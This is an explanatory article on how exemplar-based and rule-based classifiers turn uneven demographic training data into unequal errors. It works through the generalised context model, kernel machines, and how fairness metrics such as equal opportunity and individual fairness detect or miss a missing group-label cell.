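# Fairness when classifiers generalise by similarity to training examples drawn unevenly from demographic groups

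## Learning from examples, learning from rules, and uneven group data

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It might sort loan applicants by whether they are likely to repay, or photographs by whether they show a blond person. Most classifiers learn from examples labelled with the right answer. When those examples cover demographic groups unevenly, the classifier can make more mistakes about some groups than others. Scarce data may explain much of this difference, but some of it may come from how the classifier generalises. Some classifiers rely on the one or two features that separate the categories, while others compare each new person with the training examples on every available feature, including those that mark group membership. Psychologists have argued about these two ways of categorising for decades, but how they affect fairness is a newer and less settled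 subject.

### Why the data never settle the answer

In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat a classifier as a function f that takes the observed features X of a case (such as credit history and income) and returns a prediction of an unknown outcome Y (such as whether a loan is repaid). A learning algorithm produces f from training examples, each of which pairs a case's features with a label giving the correct answer. The accuracy of f is the probability that its prediction matches the outcome, P(f(X) = Y).

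We want f to label new cases, but many functions can reproduce every label in the training data and still disagree on other cases. For example, two yes-or-no features define four kinds of case. If the training data contain only three of these kinds, two functions fit the data perfectly, one for each possible label on the fourth. More examples of the first three kinds won't show which function is right.

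Something other than the data must therefore select the function, and computer scientists call this inductive bias. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and DesJardins trace the idea to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another when both agree with the examples. The bias can be a deliberate restriction, such as allowing only straight-line boundaries between categories, or an unintended side effect of the network's design and training. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) start from the same point in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, writing that extrapolation, or prediction for kinds of cases absent from the training data, is "always underdetermined by data".

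The word "bias" can be confusing in a discussion of fairness because inductive bias, which every learner needs in order to generalise, is different from prejudice. In the *Introduction* to the same textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that they mostly avoid using "bias" for objectionable demographic disparities because its meaning varies between disciplines.

### Dax and fep

Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate two inductive biases with invented categories, so that neither people nor machines bring prior knowledge to the task. Each object is either green or purple, and either a diamond or a circle. Green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", whatever their shape. Colour is the discriminant, the feature that determines the correct label. Shape is a distractor, a feature that may correlate with the label but does not determine it. The learner sees only the labelled objects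 and has to work out the rule from them.

Suppose the training data contain a green diamond labelled "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle both labelled "fep". The test object is a green circle.

A rule-based learner uses the fewest features needed to separate the classes. Here it needs only colour, because diamonds occur under both labels and shape alone can't separate them. It therefore classifies the green circle as a dax based on its colour.

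An exemplar-based learner classifies the new object by its similarity to the training examples over many or all features. The training examples it uses as points of comparison are its exemplars. Here is the comparison, with each shared feature counting for one:

| Exemplar | Label | Same colour as the green circle | Same shape | Features shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond | dax | yes | no | 1 |
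| Purple diamond | fep | no | no | 0 |
| Purple circle | fep | no | yes | 1 |

The closest dax and the closest fep share one feature each with the test object. The learner has no ground for choosing, and a slight extra weight on shape would tip it into the wrong answer. (Actual similarity-based models use a graded formula instead of a count, but the tie has the same source.)

Without the purple circle, the training data contains only diamonds, so shape no longer links the test object to either label. The green diamond still matches it on colour, and both learners answer "dax". Putting the purple circle back doesn't change the rule-based learner's answer, but the exemplar-based learner goes from answering correctly to choosing between the labels at chance, even though the added example is correctly labelled and fits the colour rule. Dasgupta and colleagues call training without any circles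 the zero-shot condition, and training with circles under only one label partial exposure. They test for exemplar-based generalisation by comparing a learner's answers in the two conditions.

They separate the exemplar and rule distinction, which concerns how many features a learner uses, from a simpler bias towards one feature over another. If the training data held only a green diamond (dax) and a purple circle (fep), colour and shape would predict the label equally well. The learner's label for a green circle would then show which feature it picks up more readily. People tend to go by shape.

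The difference is one of number, so it is a matter of degree. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, call categorisation by rule versus by exemplar similarity a "classic distinction" in psychology. They point out that the rule-following part of the model they study works just like an exemplar model that attends only to the diagnostic features. In *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, Ashby and Rosedahl describe the pure form of the theory, which holds that people compare a new object with their memories of all earlier members of each category. According to the review *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, human behaviour does not fit either theory exclusively. Dasgupta and colleagues applied the distinction to artificial neural networks and named fairness as one of the areas where it matters.

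### From shapes to people

Replace colour with whether a job applicant has the skills for the post, and shape with membership of demographic group A or group B. The four kinds of object become four combinations of label and group, or cells:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified** | green diamond | green circle |
| **Unqualified** | purple diamond | purple circle |

If the training data contain no qualified applicants from group B, a new qualified applicant from that group is like the green circle. She resembles the qualified applicants from group A in her skills and the unqualified applicants from group B in the features associated with her group. A rule-based learner that has learned to rely on skill classifies her correctly. An exemplar-based learner may misclassify her, even though it classifies equally skilled applicants from group A correctly.

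Deleting the group column from the data does not remove the problem. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification* that many features, each only slightly correlated with group membership, can together predict it accurately. In their example, a long browsing history reveals a lot about a person's gender, even though a visit to one website reveals very little. *How big data is unfair* likewise argues that any rich enough set of features typically encodes race and gender several times over. An exemplar-based learner does not even need to infer group membership from these features. Schools, postcodes and turns of phrase all count towards overall similarity, which makes members of a group more similar to one another.

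The analogy with shapes assumes that the same feature determines the label in both groups, which may not be true. Suppose qualified people in group B usually hold a certificate that hardly anyone in group A has. A rule learned mostly from group A would reject them, while a learner that used group membership, or compared them with a few earlier applicants who held that certificate, would do better. Neither generalising from rules nor generalising from examples is therefore inherently fairer. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that a rule-based system can over-generalise when the data contain many rare kinds of case.

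Tables of cells from real datasets can be very lopsided. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a standard test bed, and researchers often use it to train classifiers for hair colour. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives these shares of the data:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Not blond** | 44% | 41% |
| **Blond** | 14% | 1% |

About one woman in four is blond, compared with roughly one man in forty. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. Blond men are scarce in the data, but men as a group are not.

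### What "unseen group" can mean

People who say that a classifier has never seen a group may have quite different gaps in mind.

**A missing cell** is a combination of group and label that has no training examples, although the group and the label each occur elsewhere in the data. For example, there might be 100 unqualified applicants from group B and no qualified ones. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting mismatch between training and test data compositional shift. Its running example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In this example, the training data include every combination of bird and background except waterbirds on land, which the test data add. Formally, the test data must include at least one combination absent from training, but no new label or background. *Compositional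 World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) gives a demographic example in which blond women are the only missing combination of gender and hair colour.

Combinations of attributes with no examples are hard to avoid when a dataset describes people in even modest detail. CelebA labels each face with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* notes that covering every combination would take over a trillion images. A dataset that looks balanced by sex and by age can still have nobody in some combination of sex, age and label.

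**An absent group** has no training examples under any label. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists this as a separate basic type of shift, called attribute generalisation. Experimenters have to distinguish it from a missing cell. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image generators, used training combinations in which every individual value appeared at least once, because otherwise a test meant for a new pairing would have been testing a new value. In the dax and fep example, an absent group is the easier case for an exemplar-based learner, because training without circles gave the right answer. That result may not carry over to people, because a circle differs from a diamond only in shape, while people from an absent group may differ from everyone in the training data in many ways that affect the features a classifier relies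 on.

A rare group has a few training examples under each label, so classifying a new applicant from that group is not strictly extrapolation. Yang and colleagues call this attribute imbalance. The original Waterbirds data have a similar scarcity in one combination of bird type and background. Sagawa and colleagues report 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. Mahajan and colleagues' version has none, which leaves an exemplar-based learner without those relevant points of comparison, so results from one version may not carry over to the other.

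### Spurious correlation and accuracy by cell

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between the label and a feature that does not determine it. Sagawa and colleagues describe a dataset of sentence pairs in which words like "never" appear so often in contradictory pairs that a classifier can do well by looking for them, and then fail on contradictions without such a word. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) describes spurious correlations as patterns that tell the classes apart only between particular cells. In CelebA, for example, gender helps to separate blond women from dark-haired men, but not blond men from dark-haired men.

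It is tempting to sum up an uneven table by the strength of this correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues show why that loses information. The two training sets below apply proportions from their work to 400 imaginary job applicants, half of them qualified:

| Training set | Qualified, A | Qualified, B | Unqualified, A | Unqualified, B | Correlation between label and group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
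| One cell missing | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.58 |
| Every cell filled | 150 | 50 | 35 | 165 | 0.58 |

The correlation is the same to two decimal places in both sets, but the second includes 50 qualified applicants from group B as exemplars and the first includes none.

Overall accuracy hides just as much. Imagine a program that labels every man in CelebA "not blond" and makes no other mistakes. It would be 99% accurate and wrong about every blond man. The remedy is to compute accuracy separately in each cell, as the share of correct answers among test cases with that label and that group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures over the cells in the test data:

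worst-group accuracy = min over (y, a) of P(f(X) = y | Y = y, A = a)

Here y runs over the labels and a over the demographic groups. For the imaginary program, the quantity is zero. The name can mislead, because researchers who work with these benchmarks use "group" for each cell, meaning each combination of label and demographic group. In CelebA, the worst "group" is typically blond men rather than men as a whole.

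### From an uneven table to uneven error

An uneven table does not have to produce uneven error. The rule-based learner classified the green circle correctly even though one cell was empty. Uneven error also has other possible causes, so it does not show that a classifier generalises by similarity. *How big data is unfair* argues that a disparity in sample size can make a classifier unfair even when the data are otherwise unbiased. The labels may also be at fault. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention automated essay scoring, which learns from human graders who may have prejudices about the way some students write.

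This raises the questions of when training data drawn unevenly from groups leads to different error rates between them, and how much of that difference would disappear if a learner with a different inductive bias were trained on the same data. An audit that only compares error rates between groups cannot answer the second question, because both the data and the learner affect those rates. Answering it requires holding one of them fixed, either by training different learners on the same data or by training one learner on two datasets that differ in a known way.

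## How similarity to training examples turns group imbalance into error

With a precise model of exemplar-based generalisation, we can vary the data and the learner separately and calculate the effect on each kind of applicant. Psychologists have had such a model since the 1970s.

### The generalised context model

In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people classify a new object by retrieving stored examples that resemble it, without consulting a summary of the category. Each feature on which two objects differ is given a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the difference makes them no less similar. The overall similarity is the product of these numbers. If a difference in colour counts as 0.5 and a difference in shape as 0.2, objects that differ in both have a similarity of 0.1. Because the numbers are multiplied, one large difference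 can make two objects dissimilar however much they otherwise resemble each other. Their example is a mannequin, which looks like a person in many ways but which nobody takes for one. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, their model fitted people's choices better than models that add up the evidence from each feature separately.

In 1986 Robert Nosofsky extended the idea to features that vary continuously and called the result the generalised context model. Ashby and Rosedahl give a modern version. It starts from the distance between a new case x and an exemplar y, adding up their differences on each feature:

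distance(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

The attention weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the proportions of attention that the learner gives to each feature, so they sum to one. Similarity then falls exponentially with distance:

similarity(x, y) = exp(−c × distance(x, y))

The constant c is the learner's sensitivity. When it is high, only very close exemplars count for much. Finally, the probability that the learner chooses a label is that label's portion of the total similarity:

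P(label L for x) = (summed similarity of x to exemplars labelled L) / (summed similarity of x to all exemplars)

An exemplar that appeared more often in training counts for more. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, weights each one by its relative frequency. He also points out that this combination of distance and exponential decay leads back to Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule. A mismatch on feature j multiplies similarity by exp(−c × w_j), so a feature that gets no attention has a factor of 1 and drops out. (Other versions use straight-line distance, a different fall-off, or an extra term for a general preference for one label.)

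### A missing cell, worked through

In this example, the 400 imaginary job applicants are 200 qualified people from group A, 100 unqualified people from group A and 100 unqualified people from group B, with no qualified people from group B. Dasgupta and colleagues use the same proportions in their partial exposure condition. A mismatch on qualification multiplies similarity by a, and a mismatch on group multiplies it by b. When a qualified applicant from group B arrives, the learner compares her with everyone in the data. The last column uses a = b = 0.2.

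| Exemplars | Share of data | Mismatch with her | Similarity | Share × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, A | 0.50 | group | b | 0.10 |
| Unqualified, A | 0.25 | group and qualification | ab | 0.01 |
| Unqualified, B | 0.25 | qualification | a | 0.05 |

Her chance of a positive decision is

0.5b / (0.5b + 0.25ab + 0.25a) = 0.10 / 0.16 = 0.63

For an equally qualified applicant from group A, the matching exemplars have a similarity of 1, and the chance is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25a + 0.25ab) = 0.89. The gap arises because every exemplar from group B is unqualified, even though the learner has no rule against group B and every training label is correct.

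If the training data contained only group A, in two cells of equal size, every exemplar would differ from her on group, so b would appear in every term and cancel. Her chance would be 1/(1 + a), or 0.83, the same as for a qualified applicant from group A. Training on unqualified members of her group therefore lowers her chance by about 21 percentage points compared with training on nobody from her group. Dasgupta and colleagues measure this difference in terms of accuracy on the missing cell and call it exemplar-versus-rule propensity, or EvR.

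These figures are probabilities of a choice, which suits an experiment on people. Software usually picks the label with the higher score, so it would accept an applicant at 0.63 as well as one at 0.89. The applicant at 0.63 would still be at a disadvantage if the employer ranked applicants by score or set the threshold at 0.7.

### The tipping point

If group membership weighs more heavily in the comparison, the classifier decides against her even with the threshold at one half. The next table shows the probability of the correct decision for different values of b, with a fixed at 0.2.

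| | b = 1 (group ignored) | b = 0.2 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, A | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Unqualified, A | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Unqualified, B | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qualified, B (missing) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

When b = 1, there is no gap. When b = 0.05, a classifier that picks the more likely label rejects every qualified applicant from group B but classifies the other three combinations of group and qualification correctly. Its measured accuracy would be perfect on test data with the same gap as the training data. Fairness metrics would differ in how they reflect the problem, and some would not detect it.

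The decision flips where the evidence on each side is equal:

0.5b = 0.25ab + 0.25a

Multiplying by four and collecting the terms in b gives b(2 − a) = a, so

b = a / (2 − a)

With a = 0.2, the tipping point is 0.11, and the classifier rejects her below it. The tipping point is always lower than a, because 2 − a is greater than 1 whenever a mismatch on qualification reduces similarity at all. So with this mix of data, the classifier rejects her outright only if a difference in group reduces similarity more than a difference in qualification does.

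In a hiring tool, many small differences can combine into a large one, even if no single feature matters nearly as much as qualification. Suppose ten features, such as postcode, each correlate with group, and a mismatch on each multiplies similarity by 0.8. A mismatch on all ten multiplies similarity by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, which is just past the tipping point.

The result also depends on how many examples each cell has. Here, there are twice as many qualified members of group A as unqualified members of group B, which favours the correct answer. If the three cells were equal in size, the tipping point would be a/(1 − a), or 0.25, and an applicant with a = b = 0.2 would already be below it, with a 0.45 probability of being classified correctly. Counting shared features in the dax and fep example gave a tie, but the generalised context model favours the wrong answer, "fep", because even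 the purple diamond, which shares no features with the green circle, adds a little weight to it.

### Can attention solve the problem?

The learner can avoid the effect of group imbalance by changing its attention weights. The weights sum to one, so more attention to group means less to qualification. In the example with a = b = 0.2, attention is split evenly, and the product ab stays at 0.04 however the learner divides its attention. Moving all attention to qualification, which makes the learner rule-based, gives b = 1 and a = 0.04, and all four cells reach 0.96. If attention shifts toward group instead, the classifier starts to reject qualified applicants from group B once group gets about 59% of the attention.

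People do seem to shift their attention in this way. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky used people's confusions among 16 objects to estimate how similar the objects looked, then predicted how people would sort them under four category schemes. The predictions were accurate only when Nosofsky assumed that selective attention changed the similarities from one scheme to the next.

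Whether a machine would also shift its attention from group to qualification depends on what its training rewards. Training that only counts mistakes does not favour the shift, because for any a below one half the machine classifies all three cells in the data correctly, whatever the value of b. Most neural network training also rewards confidence in the right answer, and this does favour the shift. Moving from evenly split attention to qualification alone raises the average probability of a correct answer on the training data from 0.87 to 0.96. The data can therefore push an exemplar-based learner towards the rule, even though they never include the cell where the rule matters most. How far the learner moves will depend on how easily it can change its measure of similarity.

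### Groups that are thin everywhere

So far the group has had plenty of examples under one label and none under the other. A rare group has a few examples under each, and the problem for an exemplar-based learner is then that the examples it compares a new case with are far away. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, finds the k training examples closest to a new case and takes a vote among their labels.

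Suppose the members of each group are spread equally over a region with d dimensions and a width of one. If there are n training examples and the group's share is p, the group has np examples. About np × r^d of them lie within distance r of a new case, leaving out a constant that depends on the shape of the region. Setting this number equal to k gives the distance to the k-th nearest example from the same group:

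r ≈ (k / np)^(1/d)

With 10,000 training examples and k = 10, the distances for groups with shares of 50% and 1% are:

| Dimensions | 50% share | 1% share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.32 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 1.5 |

The ratio shrinks as dimensions are added, but only because the large group's neighbours are far away too. More data also helps less, since halving the distance in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many examples.

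Distance matters because people who are further apart are more likely to have different outcomes. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) studies nearest-neighbour predictions of a numerical outcome. If the outcome changes by at most λ per unit of distance, averaging over the k nearest neighbours introduces an error of at most λ times the distance to the k-th, in addition to the error from noise in the neighbours' outcomes. A small group's actual error may be much lower than this limit. The relevant dimension d is also smaller than the number of recorded features when those features vary together. Photographs of faces, for example, have thousands of pixels but differ in far fewer independent ways.

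Kpotufe's limit depends on the number of examples expected near the new case. Majority examples therefore do not help classify minority cases that are far from them in the feature space. Where the groups overlap and the same feature determines the label in both, majority examples can make up for a shortage of minority examples.

Kpotufe also proved that if we assume only that the outcome changes gradually, no method can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−2/(2+d)). A rule-based learner avoids this limit by also assuming that only a few features matter. If that assumption is right, the learner can use everybody's examples to learn about the small group, but if it is wrong, its predictions for that group may be less accurate than those based on distant neighbours.

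A similar result exists for rare labels. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, studied training that gives both labels equal weight however rare one of them is. They proved that the estimation error shrinks at a rate of 1/√(np) instead of the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples and p is the rare label's share, so the rate depends on the number of rare examples, np. Their theory also covers nearest neighbours, where it requires k × p to grow large, k being the number of neighbours that vote. With k = 10 and a 1% share, a vote includes an average of 0.1 rare examples. These theorems concern the share of a label rather than of a demographic group, but the same arithmetic probably applies when a classifier can learn about a group only from that group's own examples.

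The usual advice to collect more data on a rare group works when the new examples cover both labels, because they give the classifier closer comparisons. When a cell is missing, adding examples from the group's other cell makes errors more likely. In the worked example, more unqualified applicants from group B give qualified applicants from group B closer matches labelled unqualified.

### From exemplars to kernels

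In machine learning, a function that measures the similarity of two cases is called a kernel. A kernel machine gives a new case x the score

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + α₀

where K is the kernel, x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples, and the α's are numbers learned in training. The exponential similarity in the generalised context model is a kernel. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008), in *Generalization and Similarity in Exemplar Models of Categorization*, showed that this model and a later neural-network version, ALCOVE, are closely related to kernel logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Critics had argued that exemplar theories could not explain generalisation because they contain no abstraction. Jäkel and colleagues replied that kernel methods generalise very well in practice, given a suitable measure of similarity. An exemplar-based classifier may therefore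 have excellent average accuracy and still fail on a missing cell.

Ashby and Rosedahl describe another equivalence, between exemplar models and a statistical method that estimates how common each kind of case is within each category by spreading each training example over similar cases. In a missing cell, the only evidence for the correct label comes from examples in neighbouring cells.

In a kernel machine, training chooses the weight of each exemplar, which the generalised context model sets by frequency. This flexibility does not rescue the missing cell. Suppose we choose the α's so that qualified applicants in the training data score exactly +1 and unqualified ones −1, with α₀ = 0. Solving the three equations gives a qualified applicant from group B a score of

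b − a + ab

With a = b = 0.2, her score is 0.04, just above zero, while a qualified applicant from group A scores 1. With b = 0.05, her score is −0.14. The score now changes sign at b = a/(1 + a), or 0.17. This is a stricter threshold than before because a machine that fits every label exactly gets no benefit from having twice as many qualified exemplars in group A.

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) explain why her score falls short of +1. They studied kernel machines whose similarity depends only on how many parts two cases share. They proved that when such a machine is given a new pairing of two familiar parts, its score is the sum of a value for each part. Such a sum could give her the correct score. Within group A, qualification raises the score from −1 to +1, so adding the same 2 points to the −1 for unqualified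 members of group B gives +1. But a machine that can fit arbitrary training data also has to represent exact combinations, such as "qualified and A". Training assigns part of the score to those combinations, and this part does not carry over to a new one. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this loss a memorisation leak. In the example, it lowers her score by 0.96 from a possible 1.

In their example, the machine had to add two hidden numbers, and its training data included every pair in which at least one number was zero. It got those pairs exactly right, but its answers for new pairs were two thirds of the true sums. By their formula, the answers would rise to 89% of the true sums if the training data paired four values, instead of just zero, with every value.

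A second failure, called shortcut bias, is closer to the problem of groups. In this task, context determined which of two features gave the correct category. In the hardest version, the training data left out so many combinations that context alone predicted two thirds of the labels. Some kernel machines then relied on context, memorised the exceptions and got every new combination wrong, while others, with a different balance between parts and combinations, got every one right. Among the 400 applicants, group membership alone gives the right label for 75%.

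### How far a neural network is a kernel machine

It isn't obvious that this applies to neural networks, because they do not look up stored training examples. The strongest argument that it does comes from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a network's parameters in many small steps that each reduce its error on the training data. A step that improves the answer for one example also shifts the answers for other cases, by an amount that depends on how much both answers depend on the same parameters. Domingos adds up this overlap over all of training and calls the result the path kernel. For any case, the trained network's output is then its output before training plus a weighted sum of the case's path-kernel similarities to the training examples.

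Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, confirmed the theorem and extended it to training in finite steps, with an error that depends on the step sizes. They also found that, unlike the fixed weights of an ordinary kernel machine, the weights that Domingos's formula gives to training examples change with the case being classified, which makes them hard to interpret. They showed that the rate at which the network's output changes does have exactly the form of a kernel machine at each moment of training, though the kernel changes as training goes on.

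Changes in the kernel during training matter a great deal for fairness. If the kernel hardly changes, as in very wide networks or those with large initial weights, the network's design largely determines a and b before training. If the kernel does change, training may increase the effect of group on similarity, or reduce it until the network behaves like a rule-based learner. The theorem holds in both cases, so we cannot use it to predict which will happen.

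Experiments suggest the simpler theory still describes some trained networks quite well. Lippl and Stachenfeld built versions of their tasks from images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and trained three common types of image classifier on them. The sum of values for the familiar parts and combinations closely predicted the networks' answers. As the theory predicts, their answers for new pairs on the addition task were too small, and larger training sets reduced this error. On the context task, they did better than chance in the two easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest, which suggests they had taken the shortcut. The tasks were artificial and involved no demographic groups, and Lippl and Stachenfeld give no numerical limits on how far a network may depart from the theory.

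### When the harm arises

For the generalised context model, the conditions fit in one line. Suppose we add R qualified applicants from group B to the 400. The classifier accepts a new one when

R + 200b > 100ab + 100a

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, this becomes R + 10 > 21, so twelve examples are enough. An exemplar-based learner can recover quickly because each matching exemplar counts in full, and the argument that memorising rare cases protects small groups is based on the same property. Cutting the unqualified members of group B from 100 to 40 would also work, but only narrowly, because the evidence would then be 10 to 9.

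The other set of 400 applicants has the same spurious correlation, but every cell is filled. With the same a and b, a new qualified applicant from group B gets a 63% chance, compared with 32% when her cell is empty.

The harm also depends on how clearly the features show who is qualified. When a is close to zero, a difference between the groups can almost never outweigh a match on qualification. If the evidence of qualification is faint or noisy, a is closer to one, and a modest group difference is enough to outweigh that match. Setting b to 1 remedies the harm only if the same features show qualification in both groups.

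An absent group appears safe in the generalised context model only because the model compares relative similarities. In the kernel machine above, a qualified applicant from an absent group scores b, which gives the correct decision but is close to zero when the group is very different from everyone in the training data. A small constant α₀ in the wrong direction would be enough to reject her.

The values of a and b for a trained network can't be determined from its design alone, because they summarise how the network represents people, which depends on its architecture, its training and the data. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel machines, changing the depth of the network behind the kernel, or the type of unit in it, could turn complete success on new combinations into complete failure. Dasgupta and colleagues use kernel methods as their standard case of exemplar-based learning, but leave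 open which properties of a network make it behave like one. Measuring the effect in a particular network requires training it without examples from one cell, then testing it on people from that cell.

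## What fairness metrics show when part of a group is missing

Suppose an employer uses the classifier from the worked example that had no qualified applicants from group B in its training data and rejects them all. The employer's 1,000 real applicants do include some:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified** | 500 | 20 |
| **Unqualified** | 250 | 230 |

The classifier wrongly rejects the 20 qualified members of group B and decides correctly about everyone else, so its accuracy is 98%. Whether an audit finds these errors depends on the metric it uses and who is in the test data.

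### Four ways to compare groups

Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant is qualified and Ŷ = 1 that the classifier accepts her, and let A be her group. The common group metrics each require one or two probabilities to be the same for every group a:

- Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a).
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, the share of qualified people whom the classifier accepts: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a).
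- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) for y = 1 and y = 0.
- Predictive parity requires equal precision, the share of accepted people who are qualified: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a).

Here are the results for the 1,000 applicants, with a perfect classifier for comparison:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
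| Accuracy | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Selection rate | 67% | 0% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 100% | undefined | 100% |

Only the true positive rate shows the full size of the fault, because its denominator for group B contains just the 20 people the classifier gets wrong. The false positive rates are equal, so the classifier satisfies predictive equality, which Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026) treat as a metric of its own in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*.

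Demographic parity fails by 67 percentage points, but it would fail by 59 points even if the classifier made no mistakes. Precision is undefined for group B because the classifier accepts nobody from that group. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) describes a broader version of predictive parity, which also compares the share of rejected people who are unqualified. That share is 100% in group A and 92% in group B. This difference reveals the fault, but it is small because the classifier also correctly rejects 230 people in group B.

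### The case for each metric

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity as alternatives to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They object that an employer can achieve parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, which they note can happen naturally when there is little or no training data for one group. In the example, accepting 167 unqualified members of group B would equalise the selection rates but leave out all 20 qualified members.

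Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider parity insufficient but credit it with neutralising features that indirectly encode group membership. Parity also doesn't require knowing who is qualified, which is useful if the labels reflect prejudice, because equal opportunity relies on those labels.

The main argument for equal opportunity and equalised odds is that a perfect classifier always satisfies them. Hardt and colleagues add that both criteria shift the burden of poor classification from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can reduce it. Equal opportunity is the weaker criterion and usually allows a more accurate classifier. But if the training data had instead lacked unqualified members of group B, a classifier that accepted all of them would satisfy equal opportunity and fail equalised odds.

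The case for predictive parity is that an employer has to act before knowing who is qualified, so an acceptance should be equally reliable in every group. But Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that scores calibrated within each group do not usually satisfy equalised odds.

Hardt and colleagues also propose a repair, which adjusts a trained classifier's output separately for each group. This works badly here if the employer has only the classifier's decisions. Everyone in group B gets the same decision, so the adjustment can only choose among them at random. The most accurate way to reach equal opportunity is to accept all 250 members of group B, which lowers overall accuracy from 98% to 77%. Scores would help much more. The similarity calculation gives qualified members of group B a 0.32 probability of acceptance and unqualified members 0.02, so a threshold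 of 0.2 for that group would separate them perfectly. However, the employer needs examples of qualified people from group B to find that threshold.

### Fair by its own measure of similarity

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork and colleagues define it as treating similar individuals similarly, an idea that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects with Aristotle's "justice as consistency". Formally, a classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and for every pair of people x and y

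D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the two people for the purposes of the task, and D is the distance between their outcome probabilities. With only two outcomes, D is the difference in their chances of acceptance.

An exemplar-based learner already has a similarity measure, so the distance d can be defined as one minus similarity. In the example, a difference in group reduces similarity to 0.05, so two qualified applicants, one from group A and one from group B, are at a distance of 0.95. Their chances of acceptance are 0.90 and 0.32, respectively. The difference of 0.58 is within the limit of 0.95, so the learner's treatment of them counts as fair under its own similarity measure.

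If two people have similarity s in the generalised context model, each one's similarity to any exemplar is at least s times the other's. Their chances of acceptance therefore differ by at most (1 − s)/(1 + s), which is never more than 1 − s. So the model satisfies individual fairness by its own measure of similarity, whatever its training data, even though it accepts qualified people from group A almost three times as often as those from group B.

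A threshold at one half raises the difference from 0.58 to 1, which is over the limit. But Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, state the condition with d multiplied by a constant, and a constant of 1.25 is enough for the classifier to pass again. They also warn that enforcing individual fairness alone could worsen disparities between groups.

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) points out that the definition moves the problem of ensuring fairness from the classifier to the distance measure, and that a measure that uses group membership, even indirectly, can permit discrimination.

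Dwork and colleagues can reasonably reply that they never meant the learner to supply the similarity measure. They want the measure to be specific to the task and open to public debate, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. If the regulator puts all qualified applicants at distance 0 from each other, a difference of 0.58 is a clear violation.

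They also prove that individual fairness limits how far selection rates can differ between groups. The limit is the earthmover distance, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to match the other group. If only qualification counts, with a distance of 1 between qualified and unqualified people, the limit for the 1,000 applicants is 59 percentage points, the same as the real difference in qualification rates. Under the learner's own distance measure, the limit is 97 points, close to the maximum possible difference of 100.

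Getting a suitable measure of similarity is the harder problem, and Dwork and colleagues call it one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. Checking that similar people are treated similarly is also difficult, because no method based on sampling can guarantee it for every pair, as *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out. If part of a group is missing from the sample, no pair that includes its members gets checked.

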